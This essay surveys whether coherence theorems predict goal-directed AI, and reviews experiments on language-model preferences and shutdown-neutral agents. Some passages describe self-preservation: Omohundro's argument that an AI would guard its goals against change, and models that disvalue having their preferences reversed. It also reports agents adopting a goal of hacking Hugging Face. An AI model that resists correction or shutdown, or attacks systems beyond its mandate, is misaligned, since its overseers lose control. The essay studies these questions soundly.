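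Suppose a collector of marbles and matchsticks prefers one bundle to another only if it has more of one item and at least as many of the other. A coin toss between four marbles and four matchsticks gives her two of each on average. If she ranks lotteries by the expected number of each item, as the representation by a set of utility functions allows, she prefers the coin toss to one marble and one matchstick for certain. Yet she prefers neither four marbles nor four matchsticks to that pair. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), Lederman asks whether a related puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences, and he develops a new theory of choice for agents who lack them. Someone can take this problem seriously without accepting any premise about trades, but an AI system could have such preferences without losing anything to a dealer.

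## Whether the theorems restrict what an AI does

Thornley denied that an agent has to maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Another objection is that, even if advanced AI systems will be maximizers, it is unclear what anyone could predict about them from that. The axioms contain nothing about gathering resources or resisting being switched off, which are the behaviors that people who worry about maximizers expect.

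In a 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI systems, Steve Omohundro argued that an AI would try to be rational, would therefore turn its goals into a utility function, and would then protect that function from change. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names him as one of the two most prominent advocates of the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. For example, if an agent wants as many paperclips as possible, there will be fewer paperclips if someone gives it the opposite goal, so it has a reason to prevent this.

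Omohundro assumed that an AI pursues goals, because he defined it as a system that has goals and tries to achieve them by acting in the world. He used rationality only to work out how it would pursue them. The forecast about AI is more ambitious, because it starts only from the claim that nobody will be able to exploit advanced systems.

### The hospital budget in numbers

The hospital administrator in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* has $100 million and wants to save as many lives as possible. These are three of his options.

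| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train nurses in hygiene | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| Buy a dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| Pay for a child's liver transplant | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose he pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine. He could have bought the machine instead, saved two more lives and had $900,000 left over. If no such swap would save more lives, his choices are consistent with a single price per life, such as $500,000. He takes options that cost less than that per life and refuses those that cost more.

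The price needn't be exact. If no option costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, prices of $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. When some options are large, his choices may not fit any single price. With $4 million left, he may save 8 lives at $500,000 each because he can't afford the $5 million needed to save 15 at $333,333 each.

Now suppose that he cares more about children than about old people. In one decision, he gives up saving 8 old people to save 2 children. In each of two other decisions, he gives up saving 1 child to save 2 old people. If he had made the opposite choice each time, he would have saved the same number of children and 4 more old people, so he has thrown away 4 lives however he values one group against the other.

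The example works because Yudkowsky specifies what the administrator wants. He assumes that every life has some value and that saving an old person is worth the same in every decision. He acknowledges that logic alone doesn't prove that the administrator must want to save lives.

### A robot that only twitches

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. According to *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), others had noticed this before him. One such function assigns a utility of 1 to the complete history that the behaviour produces and 0 to every other history.

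A robot that twitches its left or right arm once a second, following a list of random numbers, could produce eight different sequences in three seconds. Suppose it produces left, right, right. If that history has a utility of 1 and the other seven have a utility of 0, the robot has done as well as possible. Nobody can exploit it through a series of trades, because it ranks no other history above the one it produced.

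Yet this robot doesn't gather resources or guard its power supply. If its motor burns out at noon, the history with a utility of 1 includes that burnout. By contrast, a robot trying to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to protect its motor.

Shah accepts the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem but denies that it gives any reason to expect goal-directed behaviour, by which he loosely means behaviour that looks as if it aims at some result. He thinks developers will probably build goal-directed systems, but he bases this on reasons about developers rather than on the axioms.

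He supports this with another thought experiment, about a world where an AI can predict everything exactly. The AI never has to choose between lotteries, so the theorem adds little beyond transitivity. A dangerous AI would presumably be just as dangerous in that world, but nobody would conclude that an AI is dangerous just because it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C.

According to Shah, the theorem is a compact way to describe preferences. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if the preferences are transitive, a single ranking of the ten covers every pair. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the preferences also satisfy the other axioms, ten numbers are enough to determine every choice between lotteries, and the theorem doesn't restrict what those numbers are.

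Shah's construction also covers useful machines. A program might trade shares purely for profit. A designer could give a second program a utility of 1 for copying the first program's trade when that trade is legal, and for making no trade when it isn't. The second program maximizes expected utility while following a rule that costs it money. Whether companies will build such programs depends partly on cost, since they can measure profits every day but may wait years for a court to decide what was legal.

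### How finely to describe an outcome

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, so whoever uses it has to choose the set. Savage made such a choice when he replaced "$50" with "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Shah's construction describes outcomes as finely as possible, making each one a complete history of the world that cannot occur twice.

The choice of what to count as an outcome determines what counts as a mistake. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* adapts Omohundro's example of an agent that pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley. If the outcomes are cities and bank balances, the agent has lost $150 and ended up where it started. But if they are whole journeys, it may have bought a tour that it enjoyed. Grace similarly observes that an airline hasn't exploited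 a customer who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo found problems with both kinds of outcome. If an outcome is the state of the world at one moment, the theory excludes some ordinary goals. For example, an author may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The state of the world in the last year doesn't determine whether she succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or false. If an outcome is a whole history, the theory allows her goal, but it also allows every possible sequence of actions.

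Even with momentary states, Ngo argued, an observer can't prove that an agent is incoherent just by watching it.

- The agent may be indifferent between all states, in which case every action is as good as any other.
- It may have begun with strange beliefs that made its actions look best. An observer sees only a limited number of actions, and some set of beliefs will always justify them.
- It never returns to exactly the same state. After the taxi rides the passenger is older and remembers the trip.

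In everyday life people ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same one a second later, she seems inconsistent, because we assume that refusing it didn't change how much she values it.

Ngo also pointed out that the theorem covers an agent's preferences at a single time between lotteries with known probabilities, and that the agent will never face most of these lotteries. The claim about AI concerns what systems do over time when they have to estimate the probabilities. To apply the theorem, someone has to specify which differences between outcomes matter, which beliefs are reasonable and how much indifference is allowed. He concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence as a predictor and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly vague.

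One proposed repair treats two histories as the same outcome if no designer, market or training process would care about the difference. Nobody cares which random sequence the robot follows, so a utility function can no longer favour its exact sequence over the others. The robot could still count as a maximizer that is indifferent between sequences, but it would take a much stranger utility function to describe an agent that visibly wasted something people care about as a maximizer. Ngo replied that this argument depends on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments don't add much to those facts.

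The forecast therefore has a hidden premise, which is a particular way of describing outcomes, because the theorem doesn't restrict behaviour until someone specifies how outcomes are described. Many people who doubt the forecast would accept a fairly coarse description, because they expect a useful AI to care about things like money or working software. But if they accept it, they are already assuming that the AI pursues results.

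### Resources as a measuring stick

John Wentworth thinks that Shah's construction misses the purpose of the theorems, which he says is to describe systems that don't waste resources such as money. A system prefers X to Y if it spends resources to get from Y to X. If it could have reached the same state with fewer resources in every possible case, it has wasted some and isn't maximizing expected utility. By this standard, the taxi passenger clearly fails, even if they enjoyed the tour.

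Resources are scarce almost everywhere, and even a bacterium searching for food has to use its energy efficiently. Wentworth expects the theorems to yield real predictions about the bacterium. If a prediction were wrong, biologists would learn something about the selection pressures that shaped the organism. Shah agrees that the theorems can be informative about a particular system when its resources are obvious. He objects only to drawing conclusions about an AI from its intelligence alone.

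Wentworth makes the theorems restrict behavior by adding the premise that the system generally wants more of some resource. This premise is reasonable for most systems worth studying, but it is also part of what the forecast is supposed to establish. An agent that avoids wasting money already cares about money, even if it isn't trying to accumulate more.

A critic of the forecast illustrated the gap with a school class that trades in a pretend stock market. The pupils don't care how much play money they finish with and trade only to push prices to numbers they find funny, so they leave easy profits untouched. A defender answered that these pupils will soon run out of play money, after which anyone who does want profits will set the prices. This is right if someone in the class wants profits and nobody refills the others' accounts. An AI system may not have to fund itself, since a company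 can keep paying for a system it finds useful.

### A pressure of unknown strength

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but she argues that coherence arguments are still informative. Forecasting an agent's behaviour requires judging what is probable, and Shah's argument only addresses what is logically possible. She adds that coherence depends on an agent's internal preferences as well as its behaviour. If a twitching creature has conflicting preferences, an observer can't resolve the conflict by writing down a utility function that fits its twitches.

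She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second is more likely to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

In her example, an AI assistant buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a worse membership than the original $5 one. Some utility function favours exactly these purchases. But if the assistant really wants a good membership at a low price and weighs the two inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

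Grace thinks such a change could happen because the agent corrects itself, its developers correct it, or more consistent agents outcompete it. She expects correction to leave an agent much as it was, but less conflicted. An agent with no settled view about trading between 10 and 15 blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on a rate of 12 than to develop a desire for an elaborate sequence of trades. It will then waste less and pursue its aims more effectively, so she thinks that pressure toward coherence is also pressure toward goal-directed behaviour.

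This version is easier to defend than the original forecast because it predicts only a tendency. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists roughly what has to be true for the pressure to change an agent without outside help:

1. The agent can detect the inconsistency.
2. The likely loss is large enough for the agent to give it priority.
3. The agent responds by becoming more consistent. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, since it liked each of the trades that led to the loss.
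4. The agent is able to change its own preferences.

Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, as the common answers to Allais's problem show. But she adds that engineers have often achieved quickly what evolution did slowly.

The pressure also works only where inconsistency leads to losses. It should tend to eliminate circular preferences like the job candidate's. But if Thornley is right, the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album can avoid losses without ranking one against the other, so the pressure gives her no reason to complete her preferences. It could produce agents that waste very little but don't maximize expected utility.

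Yudkowsky has replied to Shah with a similar argument about training. Reinforcement learning grades an AI on its results, so it would remove a habit of running in circles, along with any utility function that favoured circles for their own sake. This is plausible, and it is the kind of separate reason Shah asked for. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, after another AI agent had supplied it. Such incidents lend the argument some support, because they suggest that trained agents can pursue results persistently. They are direct evidence of goal-directedness, so nobody has to derive it from the axioms, but they don't show whether the agents' preferences are complete.

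### How a capable agent looks to a less capable observer

Arbital argues that people should expect a sufficiently optimized agent to look coherent to them, even if it isn't. If people could predict that an AI more capable than they are would spend $150 on the circular taxi trip, the AI could easily predict this too and avoid the trip. More generally, a sufficiently optimized agent should already have eliminated any mistake that is simple enough for people to foresee and serious enough to matter.

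The claim allows for limited computing power. Suppose an AI gives a mathematical conjecture a probability of 60%. It then considers a lemma, a smaller result that would help prove the conjecture, and gives a probability of 70% that both are true, because the lemma suggested a proof. The conjecture and the lemma can't be more likely to both be true than the conjecture is to be true, so the two answers conflict, although the AI received no new evidence. Any reasoner that needs time to think may give conflicting answers like these.

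Arbital also lists some loopholes. An inconsistency that never harms the agent isn't worth even a little computing power to remove, and Thornley's unranked options may be an example. Developers might build a powerful system by running a known algorithm on a huge amount of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. There might also be an undiscovered theory that is better than expected utility. Arbital therefore advises against a safety plan that depends on advanced AI being coherent, unless the plan has further safeguards.

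How much an observer can predict from an AI's apparent coherence depends on whether she knows its goals. If she does, she can expect it to achieve them at least as well as the best plan she can think of would. Similarly, a weak chess player can predict that a strong program will beat her, even though she can't predict its moves. If the observer doesn't know the AI's goals, she can predict only that she won't foresee its mistakes, which is also true of the twitching robot.

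*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes testing whether it is worth describing something as a maximizer, which is stricter than testing whether it is possible. It is always possible, because every object maximizes the function that gives 1 to whatever the object actually causes. If the description is worth using, the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the description.

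The robot fails this test because we have to know its twitches before we can write down its utility function, and the function then predicts nothing further. A chess program passes because assuming that it is trying to win helps us predict its play in positions nobody has seen before. The test is a sensible way to decide when to talk about goals, but someone has to study each system to apply it. It therefore can't support a forecast about systems that don't exist yet unless we have other reasons to expect them to resemble the chess program.

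### Whether the theorems are moderate evidence

One reply to Thornley gives up the claim that the theorems prove anything about how AI will behave. On this view, AI safety is already about goal-directed systems, because people want AI to achieve goals, they fear systems with bad goals, and stopping such systems is itself a goal. The task is to find the right mathematics for goal-directed systems. The axioms match common intuitions about how to pursue goals rationally, so the theorems are moderate evidence that expected utility belongs in that mathematics.

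The reply rests more on theories that use expected utility, such as control theory, learning theory and game theory. Their success suggests that expected utility captures something important, so a critic should show where these theories fail and offer a better alternative, rather than quibble with one axiom.

This answers the charge of circularity as a defence of a modelling choice. It is a form of reflective equilibrium, and physicists defend the axioms of quantum theory similarly. But the successes don't support every axiom equally. An engineer who designs an autopilot usually gives it a numerical objective, which guarantees that its ranking of options is complete. The autopilot's success shows that numerical objectives are useful in design, but it doesn't show whether an AI that learned its goals in training will have one.

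The intuitions aren't fully independent evidence either. People who have worked with utility functions for years may find completeness natural because it is familiar. Hoffreumon and Woods made a similar point about physicists and the tensor product. Aumann, however, knew the theory well and still doubted completeness.

If the reply is meant to defend the forecast, it concedes the charge, because it assumes that the AI will be goal-directed, which Shah said needed its own argument. It uses the axioms only to describe such a system. The reply also praises infra-Bayesianism, a relative of Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule, as an example of how to improve on the standard view, so it isn't claiming that the theorems establish ordinary expected utility as the final answer.

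### Stating the assumption openly

Some recent work on AI openly assumes expected utility. Tarsney calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption", but defends it as the standard account of how a rational agent pursues its goals, whatever those goals are. He is sceptical of the argument that optimization will eliminate agents that are open to sure losses, and cites critical appraisals by Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales.

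Tarsney then adds the premise that the agent's utilities come from a random draw that favours no outcome in advance. He measures the agent's power by the range of results it can bring about. Suppose one door leads to outcome 1, and another lets the agent choose between outcomes 1 and 2. Half the time, the agent prefers outcome 2 and takes the second door. The rest of the time, it prefers outcome 1, which it can get through either door, so it picks a door at random. It therefore takes the second door three times in four.

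He proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, such an agent is always more likely to choose it than the other. If the better option extends the other in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. These results do restrict behaviour, because they combine expected utility with an assumption about which goals are likely.

They also depend on how one describes the outcomes. If an outcome is a complete history, the two doors never lead to the same outcome, so neither can offer everything the other does. Tarsney's looser definition of power would still apply, because it compares the two ranges of outcomes without requiring them to contain the same ones. With that definition, he proves only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful option as the less powerful one.

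Unlike Thornley's agent, his agents also ignore their own past choices. He shows that in many situations no suitable definition of power ranks the available options, although he expects the results to be more useful for predicting an agent that has a good chance of gaining almost total power.

Levine responds to the limits of computation by presenting a model from neuroscience alongside the classical one. This model treats an agent as an active predictor. The agent keeps approximate beliefs simple enough to compute, and its goal is a probability distribution over what it would like to observe. It scores each policy by how surprising the results would be under that distribution, minus the information it expects to gain, and chooses the policy with the lowest score.

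Suppose an animal's goal distribution assigns probability 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. Surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so being warm has a surprise of 0.11 and being cold has a surprise of 2.30. The table compares three policies, using made-up chances and amounts of information.

| Policy | Chance of being warm | Expected surprise | Information gained | Score |
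|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the open | 30% | 1.64 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Return to a known shelter | 80% | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Explore a new shelter | 75% | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

If the animal chose by surprise alone, it would return to the known shelter. Levine notes that choosing this way is the same as maximizing expected utility, with each observation's utility equal to the logarithm of its probability in the goal distribution. The information term makes the animal explore instead. An exact maximizer values information only for the better decisions it makes possible, and working out that value can take a great deal of planning. The active predictor values information directly, as a substitute that takes less computation. The model therefore relaxes the assumption of unlimited computation, but it still assigns every policy a number, so it keeps completeness.

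Levine also describes logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats the probabilities as prices and requires that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. This is a Dutch book condition in which the bookmaker has limited computing power, and it comes close to the bounded form of coherence hoped for on Arbital. However, it applies to beliefs, so it gives no reason to expect an AI to have complete preferences.

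## Language models tested and trained against the axioms

Researchers can measure how closely existing AI systems follow the axioms. Most have tested language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher can cheaply give a language model thousands of choices, each in a fresh session with no memory of the others.

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to divide budgets between two goods at various prices. Such choices can conflict, for instance if a shopper buys one bundle when another was cheaper and later buys the other when the first was cheaper. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) reports that shrinking the budgets by less than 0.3% on average would have removed the conflicts, a smaller reduction than people's choices required in similar experiments. Andrews adds that a test with more goods and more budgets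 might be harder to pass.

### A utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each model which outcome it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and pooled the answers to get the probability that the model picks one outcome over the other.

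They then fitted a utility function to these probabilities. Each outcome has an average utility and a random spread around it, and the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at the time of the choice. If the gap between two outcomes' averages equals their combined spread, the model picks the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for answers chosen by coin toss. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes as models grew. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

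These results support the step from "advanced" to "satisfies the axioms" more directly than any theorem does. In one result that concerns resistance to correction, larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist change.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models. The fitted rankings correctly predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit them. But the paper reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so a consistent ranking of stated preferences may not reveal much about what a model will do.

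### What a forced choice can't detect

This procedure can detect cycles but not incomparability. If the woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album had to answer "A" or "B", nobody could tell from her answer that she had no preference. Mazeika and colleagues measured decisiveness instead. They found that larger models answered more consistently when the same comparison was repeated in a different form, which they interpret as a kind of emerging completeness. However, an agent that settles choices between incomparable options by a fixed habit would also look decisive.

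Pooling the two orders can also hide a model's habit of always answering "A". Such a model picks each outcome half the time, so it looks indifferent in the pooled data. Such habits are common. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found near-perfect completeness in most models, yet some of them didn't treat two identical portfolios alike, so a model can evidently answer every question without having a preference behind each answer. On a measure of how models treat identical portfolios, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836 and Gemma 4 scored zero.

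Mazeika and colleagues defend pooling as a way to allow for framing effects, which people also show. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the preferences stayed coherent when the team translated the questions into seven languages, relabelled the options or put unrelated text in front. This is good evidence that the utilities aren't an accident of one prompt. It doesn't show that the preferences are complete, because the model still had to choose.

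Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and also accepted "Indifferent" as an answer.

- Completeness: they asked each question in both orders and counted a violation if the model changed its choice or declined to compare.
- Transitivity: they asked about every pair in a set of three, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling a truth that leads to a death, and staying silent with the same result.
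- Continuity: they offered $20 or a lottery between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. The model's choice should switch only once.
- Independence: they checked whether mixing both options with the same third lottery reversed the choice.

Violations of the axioms were widespread among models that answered immediately, but less frequent among models that wrote out their reasoning first. Since reasoning is one of the main ways models have become more capable, this is some evidence that models become more coherent as they become more capable.

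The evidence is weaker for some axioms than for others. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompts included an instruction to maximize monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction is already maximizing expected money, so the tests mainly measure whether it can follow instructions and do arithmetic. The completeness test again had no option for saying that the choices were incomparable. In one example, a model had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. It wrote at length that it couldn't tell which was better without an interest rate, and then answered "Indifferent". That answer would count as a comparison, although the model's reasoning looks more like a failure to compare.

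Tak and colleagues also offered models a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from an urn of 50 balls in an unknown mixture. Most models almost always picked the known urn. Tak and colleagues call this ambiguity aversion, which violates Savage's sure-thing principle in Ellsberg's problem. But Ellsberg needed a second pair of bets to show a conflict, and these tests never offered a prize for black. A model that expects fewer than 25 red balls in the unknown urn would maximize expected utility by picking the known one. One model, Olmo 3 7B, seemed neutral between the urns until Tak and colleagues noticed that it was mostly following the order in which the options appeared.

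When given no goal, the reasoning models tended to maximize expected winnings in simple gambles. This too depended on the prompt. A model that had followed the odds closely refused every gamble after it was told to act mildly afraid.

### Improving one of the options

Philosophers test for incomparability by improving one option slightly and seeing whether that settles the choice. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a similar test on outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and kept the 100 sets in which the order was clearest. They compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model that picks an outcome over an alternative should pick an improved version at least as often.

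The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a model's rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The average over all 16 configurations was 59.5%. The models could tell which version was better, since they picked it 97% of the time in direct comparisons. So a model might pick an outcome over an alternative, the improved outcome over the original, and then the alternative over the improved outcome. A random sample of very different outcomes would seldom reveal this cycle.

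Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, and that the real test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They conclude that coherence doesn't simply emerge with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4, but developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. They also conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. Their figures for GPT-5.4 support this, but GLM-4.5 got worse with reasoning.

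The criterion is strict, because a single small dip counts as a failure. Most of the curves rose overall, and a curve that never falls fitted them closely. The models therefore had roughly ordered preferences with many local contradictions, which is enough to predict many of their choices but does not satisfy the axioms.

The test also does not distinguish contradictory preferences from incomplete ones. A model with no preference between two outcomes might choose arbitrarily and fail, or choose by habit and pass. To detect incomplete preferences, a researcher could let the model say that it has no preference, then check whether slightly improving either option creates one.

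### One ranking or several

Mazeika and colleagues treated inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption by having seven models compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms and the potential victims of a runaway car. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

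A mixture of rankings can produce such a cycle even if each ranking is consistent. Suppose a model ranks three options A, B, C in a third of sessions, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that several rankings often predicted a model's choices better than one did. For the runaway car, one ranking was enough to predict Gemma 4 31B's choices, while predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's took nearly five. Their method becomes less reliable at five rankings, however.

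Their statistical test uses a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. This holds if every option's utility varies by the same amount, but the formula in *Utility Engineering* lets that amount differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only C's utility varies much. The model could pick A over B 98% of the time and A over C only 69% of the time, which breaks the condition without creating a cycle. Failing the test therefore doesn't refute the formula, though the cycle about the athlete does count against it. None of the seven models had more than 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the results don't rule out larger models having fewer cycles.

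If a model does switch between rankings, it may look like a consistent agent in each session even though no single utility function describes it as a whole. Anyone making the forecast would then need to specify whether the agent is one session, one copy or all the copies a company runs.

Some studies can't test whether a rational agent maximizes expected utility, because they assume it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), for example, uses this assumption to estimate how cautious each model is. That is a reasonable way to describe caution, but the resulting curves aren't evidence for the axioms.

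### Betting against a model's forecasts

As Andrews reports, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper observed in 2025 that models which give incoherent probabilities are open to Dutch books, and that models with circular preferences are open to money pumps. They also proposed correcting a model's answers after it has given them. Their work shows that the losses described in the coherence arguments can arise for real systems, at least when someone treats the models' answers as offers to trade.

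Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how large such losses could be. They asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked 14 questions, each in a separate session. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by treating the answers as prices.

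In one set of answers, the probabilities were 40% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for "a small fall or a small rise". A bettor could buy two tickets, one paying $1 on a small fall and the other $1 on a small rise, for a total of 78.33 cents, and sell a ticket paying $1 on either event for 81.67 cents. The payouts always cancel, so the bettor keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents per ticket.

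The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, which fits the idea that more capable models are more coherent. But GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of the 15. It did better than newer models such as Claude Fable 5, which suggests that models can improve in many other ways without becoming more coherent.

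Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Random variation wasn't the main cause, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five repetitions. But when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the guaranteed profit almost vanished.

That last result is relevant to the package premise, which the Dutch book argument needs to combine separate bets. A bettor can exploit sessions that share no memory, just as it could exploit a group of gamblers who never talk to each other. One session that sees all the questions can make its answers consistent with each other. An AI system could avoid many such losses by keeping track of its bets, even if the answers it gives separately are not all coherent.

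*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest sure loss from forecasts that change over time. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability of rain on Friday, but its Thursday forecast, averaged over what it expects to learn by then, is 50%. The difference, D, is 0.1, and under the paper's betting rules a bettor can take at most D/(1 + D) of the model's starting money, or about 9%. The calculation doesn't show whether either forecast is inaccurate.

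### Penalizing violations in training

In February 2026 Andrews proposed using the theorems during training. A developer would ask a model many related questions, measure how far the answers violate the axioms, and adjust the model to reduce the violations along with its other errors. Nobody would need to know the right answers.

For probabilities, the penalty is the bettor's best guaranteed profit:

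L = the maximum, over all sets of stakes, of the minimum, over all outcomes, of the sum of stake × (result − stated probability)

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor buys a ticket from the model when the stake is positive and sells it one when the stake is negative. The sizes of the stakes can total at most 1, since otherwise the bettor could increase the profit without limit.

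Suppose a model, like the woman in de Finetti's Dutch book, assigns a probability of 0.6 to both "rain" and "no rain". The bettor sells it a 50-cent ticket on each, so both stakes are −0.5.

- If it rains, the profit is −0.5 × (1 − 0.6) − 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1.
- If it stays dry, the two terms swap places and the profit is again 0.1.

No other stakes guarantee more, so the penalty is 0.1. For an event and its opposite, the penalty is always half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities.

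| Probability of rain | Probability of no rain | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last row has no penalty even if it rains on only one day in five. Andrews stresses that coherence isn't enough, because a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and goals.

Andrews proposes similar penalties for shopping decisions and for investments under uncertainty. These use theorems about finite sets of choices, so they avoid Savage's requirement that the agent rank infinitely many acts. But the shopping test requires a complete allocation for every budget. If a model couldn't compare some bundles and picked among them arbitrarily, its choices could easily be inconsistent, and the penalty would push it towards complete preferences. In the August version of the paper, Andrews notes that full expected utility may be too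 narrow a standard, and that developers could instead use axioms that allow for ambiguity aversion.

If developers use such a penalty and it works, people will be able to predict that the model behaves roughly like an expected-utility maximizer. That prediction would rest on the model's training, as it would for a trading program rewarded for its average profit. In either case, developers can use a theorem to decide which violations to look for, but the theorem doesn't give anyone else a reason to expect that the developers will remove them.

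Training can also improve coherence without targeting it. Andrews cites a 2025 result by Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, who trained a model to forecast events by rewarding it according to what happened. The model's forecasts became harder to exploit. This is evidence for the prediction that optimization removes exploitable weaknesses, but like logical induction, it concerns beliefs and not the completeness of preferences.

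### Training agents to have gaps in their preferences

Some researchers want to train agents to violate completeness. Thornley has proposed that an agent should have preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. The agent would try to do well in the time it has but would have no preference about how long that is, so it would have no reason to prevent a shutdown.

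In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this with agents that move around simple simulated boards called gridworlds. An agent can step on a button that makes the game longer. Suppose it can collect at most three coins in the short game and five in the long one. An agent that maximized coins would always press the button. The researchers instead wanted an agent that collects all the coins it can in either game and presses the button half the time. Adding a sixth coin to the long game shouldn't change how often it presses the button, just as an extra dollar doesn't lead the woman to prefer the egg to the album.

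They designed a reward to encourage this behaviour and scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. An agent's neutrality is highest when it is equally likely to bring about each possible length, and its usefulness measures how well it does given the length. They concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

The experiment also bears on Levine's point that reinforcement learning builds in an explicit objective. Cullen and colleagues trained their agents with a numerical reward designed to produce no preference between some outcomes, so a numerical training objective needn't lead to complete preferences over outcomes. But a gridworld has very few outcomes, and the developers know the length of every history. A language model that handles a company's email faces far more possibilities, and it may be much less clear which of them count as the same length.
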